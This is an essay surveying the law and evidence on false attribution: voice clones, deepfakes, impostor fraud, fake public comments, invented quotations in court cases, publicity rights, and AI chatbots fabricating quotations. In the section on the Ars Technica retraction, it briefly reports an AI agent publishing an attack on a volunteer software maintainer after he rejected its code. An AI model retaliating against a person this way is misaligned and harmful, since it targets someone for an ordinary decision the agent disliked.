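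A familiar voice seems to influence listeners much less when they don't believe its owner is speaking. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) had 17 students watch a virtual character speak the same sentences in two voices, a clone of their lecturer's and a stranger's. With the lecturer's voice, the students' ratings of the character moved closer to their opinion of the lecturer on likability and agreeableness, but not on competence or the other traits. Neither effect appeared in a second study with 65 followers of two online creators, where only extraversion shifted slightly. With eight outcomes and no correction for multiple tests, one such result could easily be luck. The participants could see that they were listening to an animated figure, so this wasn't a test of deception. It does suggest that a false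 source influences people mainly through their belief about who is speaking, and that a cloned voice matters because it produces that belief.

If so, fake video should have no great advantage over a fake quotation in print, as long as people believe both. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested this with several thousand Americans. Some saw a deepfake of a politician in an invented scandal, while others heard it as audio or read about it. Nearly half of those who saw the video believed it, but it was no more convincing than the audio or the text. These deepfakes are now several years old, and newer ones may be more convincing. The finding is a reason to be careful about laws that cover only synthetic media, since an invented quotation in text deceived people about as often.

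### Disowning real recordings

People can also lie about who spoke by denying their own words. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers in a lawsuit over a fatal crash would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's self-driving software were genuine, arguing that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge objected that any famous person could use that argument to avoid answering for what they had actually said.

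Such denials can work, at least against written reports. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who read about or watched real political scandals and then saw an invented response from the politician. When the politician falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation, support for him rose more than it did when he apologised or kept quiet, but the same denial had little effect when the scandal was on video.

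That last result fits Rini's claim that recordings act as a check on what people say because viewers treat them as more than one person's word. But the experiments predate today's video generators, and there are signs that the advantage is shrinking. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026) collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people about whether audio clips were real. They caught 71% of the fakes, hardly fewer than listeners in a 2021 study, but accepted only 64% of the genuine clips, down from 73%. The study didn't test denials, and people who take part in a test about fakes are bound to be suspicious. Still, when a politician disowns a real recording now, many in the audience would have doubted it anyway.

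Partisanship also contributes to these errors. When Barari and colleagues asked people to sort real political videos from fake ones, party loyalty strongly affected how well they judged the real videos but had almost no effect on how well they judged the fakes. People were more likely to call a real video fake when it embarrassed their own side.

### What impostors cost

Financial loss is the best-recorded consequence of false attribution, although nobody designed the records to isolate it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from the public and from other bodies, including police forces. The FBI takes complaints through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The table gives 2025 figures from the FTC and from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

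| Category | Reports | Reported losses | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: impostor scams | More than 1 million | $3.5 billion | Posing as a business, a government agency, a romantic partner and others |
| FBI: business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.0 billion | Getting unauthorised transfers out of people who handle payments, through hacked accounts or trickery |
| FBI: tech and customer support | 47,794 | $2.1 billion | Posing as a support service |
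| FBI: confidence and romance | 23,159 | $929 million | Posing as a relative, friend or partner |
| FBI: government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | Posing as an official to collect or extort money |

Adding the two agencies' totals would double-count any victim who reported to both. The FBI's four rows come to about $6.9 billion, a third of all losses reported to it that year, but they include schemes in which the impostor posed as an invented person. They also omit some impersonation, because the FBI files each complaint under a single type of crime. A fake celebrity endorsement for a worthless investment, for example, counts as investment fraud, the largest category at $8.6 billion.

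These figures count only reported losses, and many victims never report. Adjusting for under-reporting, the FTC has estimated that fraud of every kind may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The reported figures are safer to use for trends. MeriTalk reported that complaints to the FBI about fake officials nearly doubled in a year, from 17,367 to 32,424, and that losses nearly doubled too.

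Only 260 of those 32,424 complaints mentioned AI, and they accounted for $7 million of the $798 million. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to "distress" calls, in which scammers may clone a relative's voice. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related whenever it refers to AI, so its count leaves out anyone who didn't realise the voice was synthetic and includes some who only guessed that it was. German police statistics don't record AI at all. Notebookcheck's *The cloned voice on the phone* describes a call in July 2026 to an 80-year-old woman on the Baltic coast, who went to fetch €30,000 after hearing a voice very like her daughter's, though nobody knows whether it was cloned.

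Impostors can often pose as an organisation just by typing its name. Reports of government impostors to the FTC rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages demanding unpaid road tolls in the name of real collection programmes such as E-ZPass (FTC, 2026).

The toll messages are false in both ways, since the agency didn't send them and the driver doesn't owe the money. Loss figures can't show how much of the damage each falsehood did, but few people would pay a toll to a stranger who asked for it in his own name. That is a good reason to punish impersonation as a particularly effective means of fraud, but it gives us little reason to think impersonation is a separate wrong, because the ordinary-lie view already explains these losses.

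### Twenty-two million comments

The fake comments on net neutrality are a better test, because hardly anything in them was false except the source. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments in 2017, and the New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake, counting both those from invented people and those in real people's names. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to submit most of the comments from invented people. The broadband industry spent $4.2 million on the campaign that produced the comments in real people's names, but the Attorney General found no evidence that the companies paying for it knew the attributions were false. The companies wanted a large number of comments that the agency's chairman could cite when he repealed the rules.

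The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, published a recommendation the same year that distinguishes three kinds of comment people often confuse. *Mass* comments arrive in large numbers, often with identical wording. *Computer-generated* comments are those whose substance comes from software. *Falsely attributed* comments carry the name of someone who didn't submit them. A comment can be any one of these without being the others. If ten thousand union members each sign and send the same letter, they have produced mass comments, all correctly attributed. If a farmer has a chatbot write her objection and files it under her own name, the comment is computer-generated but still hers. If a lobbyist writes one thoughtful letter by hand and signs it with a neighbour's name, the comment is falsely attributed but neither mass nor computer-generated.

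The distinction matters because the obvious remedies affect the wrong people. Deleting duplicates silences the union members, and filtering out machine-written text silences the farmer, but neither stops the lobbyist. The Conference recommended instead that agencies let people who find their names on comments they didn't send ask to have those comments removed or made anonymous. Under this remedy, the use of the name is enough grounds for complaint, whether or not the comment misstated anyone's views or cost anyone money. The argument from a person's authority over her own word would lead us to expect this.

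How much a false name harms the decision itself depends on what the comment contributes. An agency making rules has to answer arguments, not count supporters, and an argument is equally good whoever signs it, so the false name on the lobbyist's thoughtful letter did the decision no harm. A false name matters more on a comment that reports experience, such as a doctor's account of losing her connection during a video appointment, which is evidence only if there was a doctor. Most of the industry's comments repeated prepared text, so the only thing the commission could learn from each was that one more person held the view, and that information was false.

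Generative AI makes this kind of campaign cheaper and its products harder to spot, because every comment can be worded differently. In 2025 the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region received more than 20,000 emails opposing limits it was considering on gas appliances, many of them sent through an advocacy platform that advertises its use of AI. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the agency's staff had contacted a small sample of the people named as senders, and that at least three said they hadn't written. Three denials are too few to show how many of the emails were false, and people do forget what they have clicked on. But the staff had no better way to check than to ask the people named.

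## Invented quotations, reputation and personality

If a newspaper attributes an invented quotation to someone, she can usually win damages in the United States only if it hurts her reputation. In Germany, she can object because she never said the words, provided they clash with the way she has chosen to present herself. The two systems reach the same result for most quotations that make the speaker look bad, but they differ when the invented words are respectable.

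### Masson's tapes

Jeffrey Masson was a Sanskrit scholar who became a psychoanalyst and, in 1980, projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives. The board dismissed him after he presented his theories about Freud in a lecture. The journalist Janet Malcolm then taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote a two-part article, which *The New Yorker* published in December 1983 and which later became a book. Much of it consisted of long passages in Masson's voice that made him look dreadful. A reviewer for *The Boston Globe* remarked that Malcolm hadn't needed to call him a grandiose egotist because his own words made it clear.

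Masson said that some of the words weren't his, and sued for libel. Six passages were still in dispute when the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991). One quoted him as saying that two senior colleagues had treated him as an "intellectual gigolo", whose company they enjoyed in private but not in public. On the tape he had said that they thought him too junior to be caught dead with. Another quoted him as predicting that analysts would soon call him the greatest analyst who ever lived, after Freud. The tapes contained no such boast. Malcolm replied that she hadn't recorded some of their conversations, and that she had typed up her handwritten notes of these and thrown away the originals. Because the lower courts had dismissed the case before trial, the Supreme Court had to assume that Masson was telling the truth.

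Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, explained that an invented quotation can injure a person's reputation in two ways. It may contain a false statement of fact about the person, as when a newspaper falsely quotes an official as admitting to a criminal conviction that he doesn't have. Or it may make the person look bad for saying such a thing, whether or not the statement is true. Kennedy gave the example of John Lennon, whom *Time* quoted in 1966 as saying of the Beatles, "We're more popular than Jesus Christ now." If the quotation had been invented, it could have injured Lennon's reputation, and a court wouldn't have needed to decide who was more popular. Likewise, Masson was quoted as calling himself the greatest analyst who ever lived, and he didn't have to prove that this was false.

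The second kind of injury depends on who is supposed to have said the words. If a music critic had written the same sentence about the Beatles in his own name, Lennon would have had no complaint. Recognizing this injury is the closest American libel law comes to treating false attribution as a separate wrong. Kennedy added that people believe a damning quotation more readily than an attack by someone else, since few of us speak against our own interests without good reason. Forged confessions exploit the same tendency, as did emails in the New York criminal case *People v. Golb* that appeared to show a scholar admitting plagiarism.

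Masson argued that anyone who puts words in quotation marks knowing that the speaker didn't use them, except to correct grammar, has knowingly published a falsehood and so has acted with actual malice. The majority rejected this rule and held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes the meaning, including any meaning that the manner of speaking conveys.

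Part of the reason was practical. Reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with tapes cut the rambling, add punctuation and repair slips of the tongue. Kennedy saw no way for a jury to distinguish these edits from improper changes except by asking what the words would mean to a reasonable reader. He also relied on the purpose of libel law, which has existed since the sixteenth century to compensate people for damaged reputations. If a journalist changes someone's words but not their meaning, the speaker's reputation is unchanged. Libel law already forgives small inaccuracies in every other kind of statement as long as the gist is true, so the majority saw no need for "a discrete body of jurisprudence" about quotations. A year earlier, the Court had refused for similar reasons to exempt everything that might be labelled opinion.

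Kennedy still gave weight to quotation marks, and he rejected the appeals court's view that a quotation was protected if it was a "rational interpretation" of what Masson said. He wrote that readers take quotation marks to mean they are reading what the speaker said, not the writer's interpretation of it. If journalists could present their own interpretations as quotations, the marks would lose their meaning and people in the news would grow wary of reporters. He found that five of the six passages differed enough from the tapes for a jury to consider. The sixth, about why Masson had adopted a new middle name, did not. On the tape he said he "just liked" it, and Malcolm quoted him as saying "it sounded better".

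Justice Byron White, joined by Justice Antonin Scalia, agreed with Masson about knowing falsehood. A reporter who puts words in quotation marks asserts that the person spoke them, so if she knows he didn't, she is lying. White complained that under the majority's test "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much." A reporter who isn't sure of the wording can always leave out the quotation marks. But White didn't treat deliberate misquotation as a separate wrong, because the person misquoted still had to show that it could hurt his reputation. He would have dismissed a claim over an invented remark that Masson wore contact lenses, since nobody would think worse of him for it.

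Masson's case went to trial twice, and he lost. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reported in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1993) that the first jury found all five quotations false and defamatory, and found that Malcolm had falsified two of them knowingly or recklessly. The jury couldn't agree on damages, so the judge ordered a new trial. In 1994 a second jury sided with Malcolm on every quotation. It decided that Masson hadn't proved three of them false, that the fourth wasn't defamatory, and that Malcolm hadn't falsified the fifth knowingly or recklessly. The Ninth Circuit upheld that verdict in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine Inc.* (1996), more than 12 years after the article appeared.

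### The German right to one's own words

Germany's Civil Code of 1900 gave very little help to people whose reputations had suffered, and lawyers thought of defamation as a crime. The Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, protects human dignity and the free development of one's personality. In 1954 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest court for civil cases, relied on both guarantees to recognise a general *personality right*, which includes control over how others present one to the public. In that case, a lawyer had written to a newspaper on behalf of a client to demand a correction. The newspaper printed a shortened version among its readers' letters, which misled readers into taking the lawyer's own words as his personal opinions rather than a message from his client.

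Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered an invented interview in *Soraya* (*BVerfGE 34, 269*, 1973). In April 1961 an illustrated weekly had run a front-page interview in which Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, talked about her private life. A freelance journalist had made up every word, and the publisher hadn't checked whether the interview took place. Three months later the weekly printed a short statement from the princess saying the interview had never happened. The civil courts awarded her 15,000 Deutschmarks.

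The publisher didn't deny that she had a personality right, but argued that the Civil Code allowed damages for non-financial harm only where a statute provided for them, that none did here, and that judges who awarded them anyway were making law. The Constitutional Court let the award stand, reasoning that statutes are never complete and that judges may fill the gaps by drawing on the constitution's values. A publisher could therefore have to pay damages for an invented interview, but this one was about the princess's private life, so her complaint could have rested on privacy as much as on false attribution.

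Erhard Eppler led the Social Democrats in the state of Baden-Württemberg. Before the 1976 state election, the rival Christian Democrats sent their local speakers a model speech, which told voters that he wanted to test the economy's resilience, as though industry were an engine that one could push until it choked and then restart. Eppler's complaint was that he had never said this or anything like it, not that his privacy had been invaded, and he asked the courts to stop the Christian Democrats.

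In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980*, known as *Eppler*, the Constitutional Court first considered the interests that the personality right already covered and found that none applied. The remark attributed to Eppler revealed nothing private, and calling for a test of the economy's resilience isn't dishonourable. The Christian Democrats hadn't distorted a real statement either, because he said he hadn't made one.

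The Court then extended the right, reasoning that people should be able to decide how they present themselves to others, in public life as well as in private, including whether and how to share their own statements. Attributing invented words to someone can therefore violate her right if it impairs her "self-defined social image", the standing she claims for herself. Only she can say what that image is. A court that used Eppler's other speeches to judge whether the remark sounded like him would be defining his image for him. The argument resembles the philosophers' point that a forger takes over a decision that belongs to the person named.

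Eppler still lost. The court in Stuttgart hadn't been able to establish whether he had said the words, and the Constitutional Court accepted that the burden of proof was his. Because it recognised that proving you never said something is hard, it required whoever is quoting to specify when, how and to whom the person said it, so that the claimant has something definite to rebut. The Christian Democrats had done that, and the evidence was still inconclusive.

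The *Böll-decision* (1980), issued by the Court on the same day, favored the novelist Heinrich Böll. After terrorists murdered the president of Berlin's Court of Appeal in November 1974, a television commentator blamed intellectuals for helping to create the conditions for the murder. He said that Böll had called the constitutional state a "dungheap", had seen in it only "residues of rotting power, defended with ratlike rage", and had accused it of hunting terrorists without mercy. One court found the quotations completely inaccurate and awarded Böll 40,000 Deutschmarks. The Federal Court of Justice reversed the award. It thought Böll had expressed himself ambiguously, and that a quotation was accurate enough if an average listener could defensibly have understood him that way. It conceded that he had never said "dungheap" but thought the word made no difference, given the other two quotations.

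The Constitutional Court disagreed. It said that a critic's opinion is open to argument, but that he presents a quotation as a fact, and the person quoted is held to it. A false quotation therefore injures its victim more deeply than an insult, because it makes him "testify against himself". Freedom of opinion doesn't protect misquotation, because wrong information doesn't help people form opinions. The Court also thought that quoting correctly is easy, without the time pressure or difficulties of checking that other facts may involve. A commentator may interpret an ambiguous speech as long as he makes clear that the interpretation is his.

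Kennedy rejected the "rational interpretation" defence 11 years later on nearly the same grounds. He and the German judges recognised that a quotation has force because it appears to be the victim's own words, and they refused to let critics present their interpretation of a speaker as what the speaker said.

### The Eppler quotation in an American court

Suppose Eppler had sued in California under the rules in *Masson*, with proof that he never made the remark, such as a complete recording of the meeting where he had supposedly made it. The court would have to ask whether the remark could expose him to hatred, contempt or ridicule, or injure him in his occupation. The Stuttgart court had already concluded that the remark could neither disparage him nor turn public opinion against him. If the California court accepted that finding, he would lose even though the quotation was false.

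He could argue, under Kennedy's second kind of injury, that the remark made him seem careless about other people's jobs when he wasn't. The Christian Democrats presumably put it in a campaign speech because they expected voters to dislike it. But voters can dislike a politician's economic policy without despising him for it, and if libel law treated unpopular policies as disgraceful, ordinary election disputes could lead to lawsuits.

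If he somehow got past this, he would meet the material-change test easily, because he had said nothing that could have been tidied up into the quotation. If he had said something related, for instance that taxes should rise as far as industry could bear, a court would compare the two and ask whether the choking engine added a new meaning or only made the remark more vivid. Either way, he would then need clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the speech knew the quotation was false or seriously doubted it. A speechwriter who had copied it in good faith from an old newspaper would not be liable. In Germany, a speaker who has taken proper care can likewise avoid paying damages for an honest mistake. But once someone has proved the statement false, a court can forbid the speaker to repeat it, as the Constitutional Court explained in its *Order of the First Senate of 10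 November 1998*.

So the two systems disagree about whether a person whose reputation is intact has lost anything, not about the material-change test, the best-known part of *Masson*.

German law may not go as far as this suggests. If a newspaper invented the mayor's thanks to the bridge crew and printed them as a quotation, American libel law would give her no remedy. In Germany, the invented words would have to impair the image she claims for herself, but these words fit that image. The Court's reasoning about who gets to decide what she says would support her, but its test might not. Neither Eppler nor Böll complained about words he would gladly have said.

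### Interviews, bylines and identity

Many American states also allow a claim called *false light*. It covers publicity that presents someone falsely in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, even if it isn't defamatory. In *What's in a Voice?* (2022), Wells-Edwards recommends it to victims of voice cloning but notes that not every state recognises it.

Such claims can cover even words that nobody would mind having said, as a flattering fake interview with Clint Eastwood shows. In December 1993 the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid, printed an "exclusive interview" in which he chatted about taking turns to get up at night with his new baby. Eastwood had never spoken to the paper. It had bought the piece from a freelancer, who said he had taped the conversation and then erased the tapes. In *Eastwood v. National Enquirer, Inc.* (1997), the Ninth Circuit thought it more likely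 than not that the editors had avoided finding out whether the interview was real, but this wasn't enough to meet the constitutional standard, which requires clear and convincing evidence.

The judges upheld the jury's $150,000 award on a different ground. An *Enquirer* editor's name on the article, the word "exclusive" and phrases such as "said with a chuckle" implied that Eastwood had given the *Enquirer* an interview, and the editors knew that he hadn't. On this theory, Eastwood could have won even if he had said every word to the freelancer. The judges still tied the award to reputation, since his fans might have thought that he was a hypocrite about his privacy or that his career was over. Although he had sued for invasion of privacy, misuse of his name and likeness, and false endorsement, the Ninth Circuit later relied on the decision in a false light case, *Solano v. Playgirl Inc.*

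English judges did something similar for a man after two journalists entered his private room to photograph and interview him. The conversation did happen, but according to 5RB, a London barristers' chambers, the court held that any article implying he had given informed consent to the interview would be a malicious falsehood.

England also has a statute against false attribution, though it is part of copyright law. Parliament created what the Open Rights Group's *Moral rights* calls a "tort of misattribution" in 1956 and replaced it with a broader set of authors' rights in 1988. Someone can sue over a work falsely attributed to her without showing that it harmed her reputation. In *Moore v News of the World* (1972), the singer Dorothy Squires, the former wife of the actor Roger Moore, sued over an article that told her story in the first person under her name but that a journalist had written.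 The Court of Appeal agreed that the jury should decide what impression readers would get, and she kept an award of £4,300 for libel and £100 for the false attribution. The £100 is a fair indication of how little the false attribution was worth once the jury had compensated her separately for the harm to her reputation.

The English right has two limits. In *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd* (1998), the judge held that a court must settle on the single meaning that the publication conveys, so it isn't enough that some readers could reasonably have taken the claimant for the author. The right also applies only to a literary, dramatic or artistic work, or a film, so it covers a fake article more easily than a single fake sentence. Australia's version instead protects the real author, who can stop others from crediting her work to someone else. In *Meskenas v ACP Publishing*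 (2006), a painter won damages from a magazine that had attributed his portrait of a heart surgeon to another artist. The wrongly named artist would have had no claim under that right.

Italian courts come nearest to the German approach. In 1985 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, ruled for Umberto Veronesi, a leading cancer specialist. Veronesi had told an interviewer that all cigarettes cause cancer, though some light ones might do less harm. A cigarette advertisement then cited him as saying that cigarettes of this type cut the risk almost in half. The court recognised a *right to personal identity*, under which others may not misrepresent a person's intellectual, political, religious or professional commitments, even in ways that do not dishonour that person. Unlike the judges in *Eppler*, it measured the misrepresentation against the identity that others knew, or could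 have discovered with ordinary care. Veronesi could point to a public career spent fighting cancer, but someone who had kept his convictions private would have had a weaker case in Italy than in Germany.

### Policing one's own image

If a politician alone could define his image, he might use the courts to suppress accurate reports that contradict it. For example, a minister who promised one thing in public and said another over dinner could ask a judge to suppress the dinner remark as out of character.

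The Federal Constitutional Court addressed part of this worry in its 1998 order. Two anti-cult groups had written to the press and politicians to protest that a well-known artist being considered for a concentration camp memorial promoted Scientology. A Scientology magazine had printed an interview and an advertisement in which he appeared to praise it. He replied that he hadn't approved the article and had broken with Scientology in 1992. The Court said that nobody has a right to appear in public only as he sees himself or would like others to see him, and that people must generally put up with true statements. It still ruled for the artist, because the lower court had refused to determine which of the statements were true.

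This is consistent with *Eppler*, where Eppler's view of himself would have mattered only once he had shown that the words weren't his. The right therefore can't help a minister who made an awkward remark that a dinner companion recorded. The danger is that a minister can deny remarks nobody recorded, much as Tesla's lawyers refused to confirm real recordings of Elon Musk. The result then depends on who has the burden of proof. If journalists had it, any politician could challenge any quotation from an untaped conversation. *Eppler* puts it on the politician, once the journalist has given the time, place and audience. That protects reporting, but people whose opponents invented a quotation will sometimes lose, and Eppler may have been one of them.

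The worry is more serious with pictures. A business magazine printed a satirical photomontage of the head of Deutsche Telekom that slightly altered his face. The Federal Constitutional Court (2005) held that the personality right protects people against manipulated pictures that look authentic. The European Audiovisual Observatory summarises the reasoning as follows: viewers assume that an unmarked picture shows what a person really looks like, so the alteration is a falsehood that free speech doesn't protect, even in satire. Critics of these rights fear that powerful people will use them to police their image, as a man does when he can go to court over the shape of his face in an obvious joke.

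These rights restrict critics least when they apply to verbatim quotation. The commentator who attacked Böll could have said that Böll's speech struck him as contempt for the state. He would have had to defend that as his own opinion, but he could still have made the same criticism.

### Quotations that nobody chose

All these rules developed in response to people who made up quotations or carelessly printed ones that others had made up. Language models now produce made-up quotations without anyone intending it. In February 2025 the BBC reported that it had asked four AI assistants 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or didn't appear in the article. That May, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that credited Isabel Allende and other living novelists with books that don't exist. The freelancer who compiled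 it had used AI and hadn't checked the results. The novelists would struggle to use the English right against false attribution, because there was no work to attribute.

A 2026 case tests *Masson* more directly. In February, the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that contained invented quotations from Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software. The article was about an AI agent that had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The reporter explained that he had been ill, had tried to use AI tools to extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, and had mistaken a chatbot's paraphrases for Shambaugh's own words.

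If the paraphrases kept Shambaugh's meaning, he has no libel claim under *Masson*, and he would have none even if the reporter had written them on purpose. The site's editors retracted the article anyway, because Shambaugh hadn't said the words. Kennedy's tolerance for reconstructed quotations also makes less sense here, because he had in mind an interviewer who heard the conversation and was doing her best to recover it from notes. This reporter used a chatbot's paraphrase of a blog post that he could have copied word for word.

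If an invented quotation were harmful, a court would also have to consider fault. George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, argues that the actual malice standard covers someone who makes a deepfake, since he knows that the scene never happened, whatever he says about his motives. The standard is harder to meet against a reporter who trusts a chatbot, because he believes the quotation is real. The *Eastwood* judges repeated the rule that failing to investigate before publishing doesn't amount to actual malice, even when it falls far below professional standards, although deliberately avoiding the truth does. A politician or film star might therefore have no remedy for a damaging quotation that a careless reporter took from a chatbot, while a private person could often recover for negligence.

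Courts have been much less forgiving when lawyers do the same thing. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. He said he had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and hadn't realised it would invent material. The court fined him $10,000 without asking whether he knew the quotations were false or whether the judges he had misquoted had suffered any injury. A lawyer has to read what he cites, which is the same duty that the German judges in *Böll* thought so easy to perform. That duty also gives the best answer for journalists, because it puts the fault on whoever passed the words on as a quotation without checking the original, even though he didn't choose them.

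When a chatbot gives an invented quotation straight to a user, with no reporter or lawyer in between, the obvious party to hold responsible is the company that runs it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. It told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement, and then gave him text that it presented as part of the complaint. The real suit didn't involve Walters. The journalist soon realised this and published nothing. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable user, warned that ChatGPT makes mistakes, wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, and partly because Walters hadn't shown negligence, actual malice or any loss.

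German law would make it easier to stop the company from repeating such an invention, because a claimant can get an injunction without proving fault. In September 2025 a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded, though that claim was in Grok's own words rather than an invented quotation. For an invented quotation, OpenAI's defence would also have to overcome the rule in *Böll* that whoever presents an interpretation must mark it as one where it appears. Quotation marks around a particular sentence still indicate that somebody said it, even if a general warning has been given that some of what users read will be wrong.

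## Rights over name, voice and likeness

If a toothpaste company puts the mayor's picture in an advertisement without asking her, she can sue in most American states even if it doesn't harm her reputation. The *right of publicity* is a right under state law against unauthorised use of one's name, voice or likeness, usually for commercial purposes. Under California's judge-made law, she would have to prove that the company used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. The journalist Julia Angwin sets out this test in her complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a lawsuit over writing advice that an AI tool gave in her name, and counts the fee she was never paid as an injury. New York's statute requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade.

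Under either rule, the mayor can win without showing that the advertisement was false or misled anyone. In *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, Schneider (2026) explains that a publicity claim is about whether a company used someone's identity, while a copyright claim is about whether it copied someone's creative work. A company can therefore buy all the rights to a song and still be liable to the singer.

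### From privacy to property

American judges first treated the unauthorised use of a person's name or picture as an invasion of privacy. In 1902 New York's highest court refused to help Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of posters without her consent. After a public outcry, the state legislature banned such advertising the next year. Georgia's Supreme Court recognised a right of privacy in 1905, in a case that also involved false attribution. A life insurer had printed a photograph of the artist Paolo Pavesich beside a statement, presented as his, that he had bought one of its policies. He had neither bought one nor said so. The judges ruled for him on privacy, and also thought the advertisement could be libellous, because friends who knew he had no such policy might think he had been paid to lie.

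Privacy was an awkward legal basis for claims by people who were happy to appear in advertisements for pay. In *Haelan Laboratories v. Topps Chewing Gum* (1953), a gum company had paid baseball players for the exclusive use of their photographs, and its rival Topps had signed some of the same players. Topps argued that a player who consented was only promising not to sue for invasion of privacy, so the first company had bought nothing it could enforce against anyone else. Judge Jerome Frank, of the federal appeals court in New York, replied that a player also had a right in the publicity value of his photograph and could sell it exclusively. He suggested calling this a "right of publicity". The companies were fighting over who had bought the right to use pictures of real players, not over whether anyone had been deceived.

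*Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988) applied the same idea to an imitated voice. Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance", which she had recorded in the 1970s, in a car commercial, but her manager refused. The agency, which had the copyright owner's permission to use the song, then hired Ula Hedwig, one of Midler's former backing singers, and told her to sound as much like the record as she could. People who knew Midler told her that the commercial sounded exactly like her.

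California's statute didn't help Midler, because it covered the use of a person's own voice and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. The Ninth Circuit allowed her claim under judge-made law. It held that a seller who deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product has taken something that isn't theirs. The judges wrote that to impersonate Midler's voice was "to pirate her identity". A jury later awarded her $400,000.

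Some listeners must have thought that Midler was singing for Ford, so the commercial was a kind of false attribution. But the judges described the wrong as piracy, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. An announcement at the end of the commercial naming Hedwig as the singer might not have protected Ford from liability.

### Four interests behind one right

Robert Post and Jennifer Rothman, two American law professors, argue in *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020) that courts have used the name "right of publicity" for several kinds of claim. They identify four interests the right can protect: the value of a person's performance, the commercial value of her identity, her dignity, and her autonomy in deciding how to present herself.

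A person's right of publicity can be violated without any false attribution. In 1977 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, to sue a television station that had broadcast his whole 15-second act. The footage was genuine and showed Zacchini himself, but he complained that people who could watch the act at home wouldn't pay to see it.

Commercial value is only partly connected to false attribution. A fake endorsement can damage it by making customers think a celebrity recommends something bad, but a company can also exploit a famous face without misleading anyone. False attribution threatens dignity when the words are degrading. Autonomy is the interest closest to the German personality right and to the argument that a forger takes over a decision that belongs to the named person.

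A jury valued several of these interests separately after the snack company Frito-Lay hired a singer to imitate Tom Waits in a radio commercial for Doritos. Waits had said publicly that musicians shouldn't do commercials. The jurors awarded him $100,000 for the fee he could have charged, $75,000 for harm to his professional standing and $200,000 for injury to his peace, happiness and feelings, plus $2 million in punitive damages. The largest compensatory award was therefore for something much like false attribution, since listeners thought he had agreed to do a commercial despite his public opposition.

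But he could recover it only because the imitation was used to sell crisps. When the stranger emails the residents in the mayor's name to thank the bridge crew, he deceives every reader, but a publicity claim would almost certainly fail because he isn't advertising or selling anything.

A person can also bring a likeness claim when nothing has been falsely attributed to him. Reface is an app that puts users' faces onto the bodies of famous people in video clips. Kyland Young, a former reality television contestant, sued its maker under California's statute, and in September 2023 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, according to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*. California gives a defence to someone who has significantly transformed the likeness, but the judge didn't accept that this defeated the claim at such an early stage. A user who pastes her own face over Young's knows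 that he didn't make the clip with her, so if Young has been wronged, it is because the company made money from his image.

### Confusion about endorsement

American law does have a claim that depends on what the audience believes. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, forbids using a name or symbol in commerce if that is likely to confuse people about whether someone is connected with a product or approves of it. Lawyers call this *false endorsement*. Woody Allen won on this ground in 1985 against a chain of video shops that had used a lookalike in an advertisement. New York's statute protects a person's "portrait or picture", and the judge wasn't sure that a photograph of a lookalike counted. She didn't have to decide, because customers were likely to think that Allen had endorsed the shops. Her order allowed the lookalike to appear in advertisements that made clear he wasn't Allen.

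A prominent enough label can defeat a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, but not a right of publicity claim. Tom Waits sued on both grounds and won $100,000 for false endorsement, but the appeals court struck out that award because it compensated him twice for the same injury. False endorsement is closer to false attribution than the right of publicity is, but it covers only the false message that a particular person is associated with a product or service, so it usually doesn't cover a forged resignation letter or apology.

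*Lehrman v. Lovo* tested both claims on cloned voices. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are professional voice actors. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) recounts that people who turned out to be employees of Lovo, an AI voice-over company, hired them through the freelance marketplace Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. The actors say they asked how the clients would use the recordings and were told it would be for research or internal tests. They allege that Lovo then used the recordings to build synthetic voices, which it sold to subscribers under invented names.

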